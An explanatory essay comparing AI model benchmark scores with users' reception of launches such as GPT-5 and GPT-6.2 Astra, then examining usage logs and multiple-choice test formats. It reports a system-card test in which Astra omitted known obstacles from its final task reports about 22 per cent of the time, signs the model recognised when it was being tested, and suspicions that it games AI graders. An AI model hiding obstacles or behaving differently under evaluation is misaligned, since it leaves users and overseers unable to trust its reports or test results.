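Some complaints were about absurd mistakes. Kieran Healy, a sociologist at Duke University, posted a conversation in which GPT-5 insisted that "blueberry" has three b's. Language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so counting letters is hard for them, especially when they answer without reasoning first. The mistake is harmless, but anyone can spot it, and it looks bad next to a promise of PhD-level expertise.

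The change of tone was partly deliberate. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and it trained GPT-5 to flatter them less. In OpenAI's test, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Many users found the new replies short and cold. If they had enjoyed the warmth that came with the flattery, they could be describing the same change that OpenAI reported as an improvement.

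OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some people who had come to think of it as a friend or partner mourned it. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and that suddenly removing old models was a mistake.

GPT-4o scored 30.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 without reasoning scored 52.8 per cent. People who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 therefore got a model that was better at least at coding, even while the router was broken. The broken router can explain why a former o3 user thought GPT-5 was stupid, but it doesn't explain well why people wanted GPT-4o back.

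### OpenAI's response to the GPT-5 complaints

Altman promised on 8 August that subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would double their GPT-5 limits. By 12 August all paying users could select GPT-4o again, and users could choose between the router, the fast model and the reasoning model. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question". Altman told reporters that month that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch.

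OpenAI made these changes within about a week, so it is hard to say which of them people cared about most. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. This is weak evidence that the critics had accepted GPT-5, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and newer models had come out. The 0.1 per cent also amounts to several hundred thousand people.

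The same complaints returned with later models. Within a day of GPT-5.2's release in December 2025, people on r/ChatGPT called it too corporate and a step backwards from GPT-5.1, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025). People now missed a member of the GPT-5 family, which suggests that some of the anger was about change itself. But change can't explain all of it, because the mood on Reddit tended to improve around Anthropic's releases, which also changed the models people used.

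### GPT-6.2 Astra: the scores

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommended Astra "for your hardest projects". On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI noted that Fable's published result on that test leaves out nine tasks in which a substitute model had replaced it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra also gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work.

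Outside testers also rated GPT-6.2 Astra highly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second on the company's index of general ability, with a score of 62. That is 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and 3 below Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra cost an average of $4 per task and Fable $26.54, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Fable's lead depends on its most expensive setting, since Mowshowitz points out that it also scores 62 one setting down.

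Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that a model has to work out by playing them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported a score of 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. OpenAI's previous flagship had also used an adapted setup. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) describes that setup, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher score better indicates what Astra can do in software built for it, while the lower one allows a fairer comparison with rivals. Neither score shows how Astra will behave in another company's software.

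### What the preview testers disliked

GeekPark reports that Matt Shumer, a technology entrepreneur, posted eight minutes after the launch that the model was basically unusable. He based this on earlier testing. Mollick, who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and strange. He considered it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no obvious progress.

The testers complained mainly about how the models handled long tasks. Keverenge describes models that got stuck in loops, gave up too early and wrote needlessly confusing summaries. Mowshowitz adds that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and often does more than the task requires. People had to keep steering it, which is a serious defect in a model meant to work alone.

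Theo Browne, a programmer with a large online following, called GPT-6.2 Astra OpenAI's worst launch ever. He tests models on an attempt to rewrite TypeScript, a widely used programming language, in another language, Rust. He had already spent more than $300,000 on the project, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. After Astra had tried for days to improve his code, the code performed worse than before.

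Browne also praised Astra at length. He thought it was excellent at reviewing code, where it noticed problems other models missed, and world-class at 3D work and games. He found the code it wrote much better than before, and was amazed by how well it operated a computer. His verdict was harsh because he did not think these strengths made up for the trouble of working with it.

Artificial Analysis' results support his view of the 3D work. People who judged interactive 3D scenes rated Astra at 1318 and Fable 5.2 at 1271. If the scale works like Arena's, people would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time.

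The Chinese report also cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's engineers had abandoned Astra for Sol. OpenAI said that many employees used Sol by default. Sol is cheaper and has a very fast version, so their use of Sol isn't strong evidence that they disliked Astra.

### OpenAI's defence

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed substantial changes the company made in the last three or four days before launch. This is plausible for Shumer, who can hardly have spent long with the final version when he posted. So some of the first reviews and the published scores may have been based on slightly different models, as happened with Llama 4.

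But the changes do not seem to have solved the problem. In his launch announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would make this a priority for future releases. Sottiaux also conceded that ease of use and creative taste needed work. Ten days after the launch, by which time any subscriber could have tried the released version, Mowshowitz still found that most people disliked it.

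### Did the scores and the testers really disagree?

The headline scores disagreed with the testers, but several less prominent results matched the testers' judgments. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which are models that work on software by themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on it than GPT-6 Astra, and Sol did 3 points worse than its predecessor. Most of Sol's drop came from a test of questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

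OpenAI had also measured something close to the complaint about reports. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which checks whether a model's final report mentions an obstacle the model ran into. On coding tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra left out a known obstacle 22.28 per cent of the time, compared with 11.09 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

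At that rate, a user who gives the model five such tasks has a 72 per cent chance of receiving at least one report that hides a known problem, assuming the tasks are independent. With GPT-6 Astra the chance is 44 per cent. Everyday tasks may contain fewer obstacles than the test's tasks, in which case both figures are too high. A user who has caught the model doing this once has to check all its other reports. The test does not measure whether a report is readable, so it supports only part of what the testers said.

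In the system card, OpenAI also reported more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being tested (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. The reported signs don't show how much this recognition affected any particular score.

Artificial Analysis' figures imply that Astra costs $22.54 less per task than Fable 5.2 on its most expensive setting. For a user whose time is worth $60 an hour, about 23 minutes of extra steering cancels that saving. A benchmark that counts only the cost of running the model leaves out the user's time, even if it measures the model's ability accurately.

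### GDPx and the argument about hard problems

The best case for believing the scores comes from GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3 per cent, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came sixth with 10.1 per cent, although some people online were calling it the best model in the world.

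Kan and colleagues argued that most people who post about models do not have problems hard enough to show the difference between them, so their opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. The firm's staff agreed that OpenAI's new models were "extremely unpleasant to work with", but thought their ability made up for it.

There is something to this. If two models can both do everything a person asks, that person has no way of finding out which is cleverer, and will reasonably choose the nicer one. The contrast with Neon is also quite large. With 206 tasks, a score near 19 per cent has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so Astra's 9-point lead over Neon is unlikely to be luck. (Its lead over Fable could easily be.)

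The argument is a weak reply to Astra's critics, though. Browne was trying to rewrite a programming language, which is hard. Kan and colleagues also found that Astra was bad at software engineering, so their benchmark results matched his judgment on the work he cared about. And a model that leads GDPx still fails about four tasks in five, as Galactica did on competition maths problems.

Much of Astra's lead on GDPx also comes from one field, alignment, where the tasks test whether a model behaves properly. SemiAnalysis reported, in posts quoted by Mowshowitz, that Astra scored 37.6 per cent on these tasks and Fable scored 9.3 per cent. If all 11 fields count equally, that gap accounts for about 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable. OpenAI also came first in a second ranking, which left out alignment, biology and cybersecurity and gave partial credit for unfinished work, so its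 first place doesn't depend on alignment alone.

Much of the gain in alignment came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting. A hospital would want this, but a programmer who leaves the model to work overnight may be annoyed to find in the morning that it stopped to wait for an answer. The same behaviour could therefore raise a score and frustrate a user, though nobody has shown that it caused the complaints about steering.

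Kan and colleagues blamed the unpleasantness on OpenAI's training, which they think relied very heavily on reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for results, and gave the model poor examples of good behaviour to imitate. Mowshowitz similarly suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. Either explanation would account for both the high scores and the unhappy users, but both are outsiders' guesses, since only OpenAI knows how it trained the model.

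### A warmer welcome for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks earlier, on 3 September 2026. The two models make a useful comparison because they came from the same company, shared a name and did similar work.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, November version | 57 | 62 |
| Artificial Analysis coding agent index | No difference | No difference |
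| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 99.9% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Known obstacle left out of the report | 11.09% | 22.28% |
| Early reception | Fairly warm | Mostly negative |

The newer model did at least as well on every measure of ability in the table, but people liked it less. It did worse only on a measure of honesty in reporting. That fits the testers' complaints, but the two models must differ in many ways that nobody measured, and two launches are far too few to establish a pattern.

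The comparison counts against the common explanation that people were disappointed because OpenAI had promised too much. It promised far more for GPT-6 Astra in September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called that model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as the world's most intelligent. If grand promises were enough to spoil a reception, GPT-6 Astra should have been received worse than GPT-6.2. People may still have been disappointed because they judged GPT-6.2 by the standard that GPT-6 had set.

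Gains on a general index did not predict the reception either. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis gave it a rounded score of 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. (The table shows 57 because Artificial Analysis later changed its index.) GPT-6 Astra still had a fairly warm reception, while a model that had gained 5 points had a cold one. Narrower tests did show large improvements in September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a model complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3 per cent.

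OpenAI also claimed in September that the new model was better at understanding what users meant, which is nearly the opposite of what people said about GPT-6.2. In a quote selected by OpenAI, a customer at the trading firm Jane Street said that GPT-6 Astra's communication was easier for developers to follow.

Independent praise was more qualified. The newsletter Every titled its review *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*. Its reviewers got writing and designs they wanted to keep, and Dan Shipper, one of the testers, was enthusiastic about how the model operated a computer. But they thought Fable 5.1 was better at building complicated apps, and they disliked that GPT-6 Astra tended to add text and buttons nobody had asked for, so "warm" is a relative term. Mollick's remark about GPT-6.2 is more useful here because he was comparing OpenAI's own releases, and he evidently thought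 the September model had been an advance.

### A few testers and four bad launches

Most of the evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a few well-known people who had used it for days on work they knew well. Their descriptions of its faults are therefore valuable, but they do not show how many users ran into those faults. The reviewers also did not choose their tasks at random, so three hostile reviews from people who all write software are much weaker evidence about the model in general than three from people with different jobs.

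Galactica, Llama 4, GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also famous because their launches went badly. When a model scores well and people like it, there is no disagreement to write articles about. These four launches can show how scores and opinions come to disagree, but finding out how often they do would require a complete list of releases and a record of the reaction to each one.

GPT-6.2 Astra's first reviews might well have been much more favorable if OpenAI had given early access mainly to scientists and 3D artists. On Artificial Analysis' tests, the model made no progress in coding, but it led in one of the two main science tests and produced the best 3D scenes.

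## Usage logs: how real requests differ from test questions

The loudest critics of GPT-6.2 Astra were programmers who judged it on code. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as advice or help with an email. Chatbot companies log these conversations and sometimes publish statistics about them, so anyone can compare what people ask with what the tests contain.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts. The sample held 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, but to protect privacy, none of them read the messages. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers checked the results against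 human judgments of a public set of conversations.

Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, made up 28.3 per cent of messages. Writing made up 28.1 per cent, seeking information 21.3 per cent, and computer programming only 4.2 per cent. More than half of the writing requests started from text the user already had. Editing or criticising such text accounted for 10.6 per cent of all messages, and translating it for another 4.5 per cent.

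The same three kinds of request were still the most common in mid-2026, although images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). But these figures leave out a lot of professional work, because OpenAI excludes company accounts and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the data probably understate business and technical use.

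Claude's users look quite different. For *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) drew samples of one million conversations in February 2026. On Claude.ai, its chat product, 35 per cent of conversations concerned tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) instead sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the largest category at 17 per cent. Documents and reports made up 15 per cent, guidance 11 per cent, and code and technical work about a sixth. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because a programmer who asks why some code fails has a computing task but may receive an explanation.

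The unit of counting also matters, because OpenAI reports shares of messages and Anthropic reports shares of conversations. If one conversation in ten is a coding session of 13 messages and the other nine are single messages, coding makes up 10 per cent of conversations but 59 per cent of messages. A new model's reception depends on the share of people who would judge it on code, which neither figure measures.

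Usage logs also give more weight to people who type more, although a casual user's opinion of a new model can spread as widely as a heavy user's. For a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. Participants had an average of 162 conversations but a median of only 60, so a minority of heavy users supplied most of the data.

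The donated histories also contained uses that are not visible in OpenAI's broad categories, such as Urdu–English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria. Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants do small paid tasks online, so they do not represent their countries' populations, and the researchers expect fewer of them to have office jobs.

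Even for a single product, the mix of requests changes with the day and the hour. On Claude, personal use rises from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, and recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. A chatbot launched on a Saturday may therefore get rather different first prompts from one launched on a Thursday.

### What developers test

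*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, leaving out tests with too few results. Many of the benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, code or image understanding, and some are much more popular than others.

| Test | The model's task | Models with a reported score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 61 (52%) |
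| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 56 (48%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Pick answers to university-level questions | 47 (40%) |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 36 (31%) |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | 27 (23%) |
| GDPval-AA | Produce professional documents and other work | 9 (8%) |

A student might well take an AIME problem to ChatGPT for tutoring, and SimpleQA questions are close to the way many people look up facts. But no test in the table includes a request to make an awkward email more polite or to suggest what to do about a sore knee. One likely reason is that developers often build tests from readily available data, as Bean and colleagues note. Exams are easy to find and come with answer keys.

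Real requests and test questions also differ in language. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 popular text benchmarks and found that 44 were only in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English.

The distribution shift between the tests and ordinary use is therefore large, but the tests may still rank models correctly. A new mix of tasks reverses a ranking only if the models have different strengths, as models A and B did in the invented example.

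### Short, vague and sometimes nonsensical

A test question normally contains everything needed to answer it. Anthropic notes that real prompts are often terse and informal, and these leave a lot for the model to decide. A request for a website, for example, leaves the layout, colours and wording open, whereas a request for a translation includes the text that determines most of the answer. Two models can both produce a working website, and the user may still dislike one for reasons that were not in the prompt.

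Users can add what they left out by replying. The median Claude chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. If a model handled each round acceptably 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 51 per cent of 13-round conversations would have no bad replies. Users can usually correct a bad reply, so most of the other conversations would annoy the user but still produce the post or article.

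Conversations with some AI products are typically short. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that 81.5 per cent of conversations had a single turn in logs from 956 medical visits in which patients could use a chatbot. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) reports that the median session on a travel website contained one request and the median message was eight characters long, though how much fits into eight characters depends on the language. A test of single questions would match these services fairly well in form, but almost no exam question is as short as the travel website's median message.

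Some prompts have no good answer because they rest on a false premise. Peter Gostev of Arena wrote roughly 155 nonsense questions to see whether models would object, and described the results in the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026). In one question, he asked how much of the variation in how often teams release software was due to their indentation style and how much to the length of their variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model objected at first, but then explained why both were good indicators of engineering culture.

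The latest Claude models did best, while GPT and Gemini models accepted the nonsense about half the time. Letting a model reason for longer sometimes made it do worse. Gostev read GPT-5.4's reasoning and found that the model might question the premise in one line, then write 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. He suspects that developers train models to solve tasks no matter what. An ordinary exam would not reveal this habit, because every question on it has an answer. But Gostev invented his questions, so his results don't show how often users send such prompts by accident.

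### Do scores predict votes?

The evidence suggests that test scores are a better guide to which models people prefer than one might expect, given how much the tests differ from real requests.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of 2,104 paid annotators. The annotators saw how one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered everyday prompts, and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these judgments. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to three of the Llama models, and it predicted the annotators' opinion of the fourth fairly accurately.

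But there were only four Llama models, and they differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models of the same family tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of quality will rise together. With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Schaeffer and colleagues warned against reading too much into their predictions.

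There were exceptions, though. Safety and resistance to dishonest or harmful prompts went down as most benchmark scores went up. Help with language, such as making a complaint to a neighbour sound friendlier, was uncorrelated with most benchmarks, yet editing the user's own text is one of the most common things people do with ChatGPT.

A newer comparison covers more models. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between the benchmark progress of ten models and their ratings from human voters. Individual tests varied enormously:

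| Test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.85 |
| GPQA | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.10 |
| HMMT (another maths competition) | −0.30 |

WildBench and Arena-Hard both use a language model to rate chat answers, so it makes sense that their scores correlated most strongly with people's votes. The low correlation for AIME is more concerning, because more than half of the developers' reports in Zhu and colleagues' collection included the previous year's version of that exam. With ten models, though, the estimates are rough, and a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The data rule out AIME predicting votes as well as WildBench does, but AIME could still predict them moderately well.

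One reason for the mismatch is that the arena hid the models' reasoning. A model can raise its maths score by thinking at length and then giving a short answer, but voters saw only the short answer. Of 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths, 72 per cent went to the longer one.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) tested several sets of preferences, and in one of them overall benchmark accuracy had almost no correlation with the preferences it was meant to predict. Giving some test items more weight than others restored part of the correlation, which suggests that the benchmarks contained relevant information that averaging hid.

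All these studies pool many people's opinions, but a single user's ranking of models may look nothing like the pooled one. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active Arena voters and found that their average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry method and 0.43 using Elo ratings. Such a big gap between two analyses of the same people's votes suggests that much of the disagreement is noise. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and hardly anyone votes often enough to cover them. Taste also seems to play some part, because the topics and style of a person's prompts helped to predict that person's ranking.

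### Why the leaders are hard to rank

A high correlation across a wide range of models says little about the few at the top. Suppose a benchmark ranks ten models from first to tenth, and voters agree about the bottom five but put the top five in exactly the opposite order. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences for the top five are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so Σd² is 40 and ρ is 0.76. That is higher than the 0.73 in *RSI Arena*, although anyone choosing among the five best models would have done better to read the benchmark upside down. If voters reverse only the top three, ρ is 0.95.

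In reality the order at the top is more likely to be random than reversed, because many benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues call such a benchmark saturated. They took the scores of its five best models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference.

They then defined a saturation index, exp(−R²), which is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they called high saturation, and 14 of those were at or above 0.9.

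An index of 0.7 means that first and fifth place are only about 0.6 standard errors apart. If that gap is real, the fifth model would outscore the first more than a quarter of the time on a fresh test of the same size. If the five models are evenly spaced, any two neighbours would swap places about 44 per cent of the time.

The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues treated test size. To stop a few very large tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with n items as if it had √n, so a test of 10,000 items counts as 100. If the first and fifth models on that test score 90 and 88 per cent, the index is about 0.8, which classes the test as highly saturated. But under the ordinary formula for 10,000 items, the gap is four and a half standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3 per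 cent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

There is some reason to assume extra noise, since a different wording or test setup can also change a score. Readers can seldom judge for themselves how much, because few benchmarks come with uncertainty estimates.

Changing a test's format does not seem to reduce saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between open-ended tests and closed ones, such as multiple-choice tests. Older tests and tests with fewer items were more saturated. A saturated test can still be valid, since the best models may simply have mastered it. But Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation makes a small gap in scores weaker evidence of a real difference in ability. If a new model gains one point on such a test, users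 have little reason to expect that they will notice an improvement.

### Where the leading models still fail

Two models can be hard to tell apart because both are good or because both are bad. A ranking doesn't distinguish these cases, but Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad. Gostev calculated how often they did so in contests between the top 25 models. The share was about 17 to 20 per cent before reasoning models appeared, 12 per cent after OpenAI released the first one, o1, and 9 per cent by early 2026.

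This is the share of contests in which both models failed, so each model's own failure rate must be higher. If failures were independent and voters always used the button when both answers were bad, a 9 per cent rate for pairs would mean that each model failed 30 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The true rate is probably lower, because both models tend to fail on the same hard prompts. Even so, someone who tries a leading model on a few prompts has a fair chance of getting at least one answer they consider bad.

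Progress varied by subject. The share of maths prompts for which voters rejected both answers fell steeply from about a quarter in the early data. For expert questions about software, the share fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law. Gostev suggested that developers may have concentrated less on those fields.

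People also bring harder problems as models improve, which hides some of the progress. Someone who asked for a simple game in 2024 might ask for a complicated one in 2026 and be just as disappointed. Gostev found that the games that models built for him ran but were incoherent and not much fun, and he knew of no strong benchmark that tests for these problems.

### Should a test copy everyday traffic?

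There is a good argument against fixing this mismatch by giving a test the same mix of requests as the logs. Most everyday requests are easy for a strong model, so most of the test would be questions that every leading model gets right.

Suppose that 90 per cent of requests are easy and two models both succeed on 99 per cent of them. On the hard 10 per cent, one model succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. On a test of 1,000 items with the same mix of easy and hard requests, the models would score 95.1 and 94.1 per cent on average, a gap of about one standard error. On a test of 1,000 hard items, they would average 60 and 50 per cent, a gap of about four and a half standard errors. The hard test is far better at showing which model is stronger, so Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and harder items.

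Some rare requests are also more important than common ones. A person may ask for a hundred recipes and only once whether two medicines are safe together. How often people make a request is also a poor guide to its economic value. Anthropic found that Claude processed and generated more than three times as much text in conversations about building apps as in the median conversation, and only about a fifth as much when giving a typical explanation.

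These are good reasons to over-sample hard and important tasks, but they do not justify choosing competition maths. A request can be hard because it is vague or the user's draft is messy, and a model that excels at exams may handle such requests badly. The low scores on *UXBench* show that real users' requests can be hard enough for a test.

A hard test's score also doesn't directly show users what to expect. In the example, a 10-point lead on hard items amounts to one extra success in every hundred ordinary requests, which most people would never notice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's remedy would help here too, because if a developer published results for each kind of task separately, nobody would have to choose between a test that distinguishes the models and one that describes everyday experience.

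### Satisfaction and the first day

Logs of what people typed are weak evidence of whether they were satisfied. A patient who asks one question and leaves may have got a good answer or given up. Thirteen rounds on a blog post could mean an enjoyable collaboration or a long struggle. Anthropic publishes a success rate, but it is based on Claude's own ratings of the conversations. If Claude misinterprets what users want, its ratings of whether they got it could also be wrong.

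By that measure, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. The longer-term users may have learned to write better prompts. People who had bad results may also have already left, in which case the logs contain too few of the users most likely to complain.

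Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the companies don't release the conversations. Public collections exist, but researchers disagree about which way they are skewed. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes them as tilted towards casual use, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think the best-known ones over-represent technical users.

The logs are least informative about the days after a release. People who have just got a new model may test it with riddles or their hardest problem, which may not resemble what they ask in an ordinary week. OpenAI found that six months after joining, people had tried twice as many kinds of task on ChatGPT as in their first 28 days. But that figure covers people new to ChatGPT, and many people who judge a new model have used earlier versions for years.

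Anthropic's February sample covers the week in which it released Claude Opus 4.6. Personal use was higher and coursework lower than in November, but Anthropic attributed the change partly to student holidays and a wave of casual new users, and did not identify which prompts came from people trying the new model. Its newer hourly sampling is detailed enough to do this. It showed that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The same method could show whether riddles become more common in the hours after a release.

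## Experiments on answer format: picking an option, writing an answer, helping a person

Real requests differ from test questions in both subject and form. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee does not give it four diagnoses to choose from. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) estimate that at most 7.2 per cent of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to judge or compare answers, whereas 71 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple-choice. To find out how much the form matters, researchers have kept the questions the same and changed what the model has to do with them.

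### How a list of options helps

Blind guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average. By the formula applied earlier to models A and B, a model that can answer 60 per cent of the questions without guessing, and guesses the rest, scores 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70. The share K that it can answer without guessing can be calculated from the score S as K = (S − 0.25)/0.75, which gives 0.60 for a score of 0.70. Balepur and colleagues suggest a remedy used in schools, which is to let the model skip questions and subtract marks for wrong answers. With four options, a penalty of a third of a mark makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, since 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0.

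The correction is too small if the model can eliminate some options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and can always rule out two of the four options on the rest. It guesses right on half of those and scores 80 per cent, but the formula gives a figure of 73 per cent for what it knows.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* by combining the options from several questions about the same passage into one long list. The right answers are still there, so a model that recognises them loses nothing, but elimination becomes much harder. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the strongest model lost 3 points and the two weakest lost 24 each.

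The wording of the options can also give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gets 25, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing gets 10. This shows that the options contain cues to the answer, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without this training, the same model got only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

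Some of what looks like cheating also takes knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes what reasoning models do when they see only the answer options. On ARC, a science test, the models had worked out the hidden question 83 per cent of the time when they picked the right option, and 9 per cent of the time when they picked a wrong one. Working out a question from its options is a real skill, but it doesn't help a user who asks a question without supplying any.

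Multiple choice can understate ability too. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models and found that they scored lower on badly written questions and higher on questions that had leaked onto the web. In tests of common sense, the official answer may not be the best one. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an option marked wrong as the most plausible more than 20 per cent of the time.

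### The same questions without their options

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. So for their main experiment, Chandak and colleagues had two people check questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both checkers considered specific enough to have a single answer. Seventeen models then answered in their own words, and another model compared each answer with the official one.

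On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best scored about 60 per cent. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while Llama 4 Scout dropped a long way on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had more training for chat, which is plausible but untested. With 126 questions, a score has a standard error of about 4 points, so some of the smaller moves are probably due to chance.

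*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and medical questions. Its main comparison covers 12 models and 2,576 questions from three exam-style tests. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent with answer options to 50.9 per cent without them, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

| Model | With options | Without options | Change in rank |
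|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | Stayed 1st |
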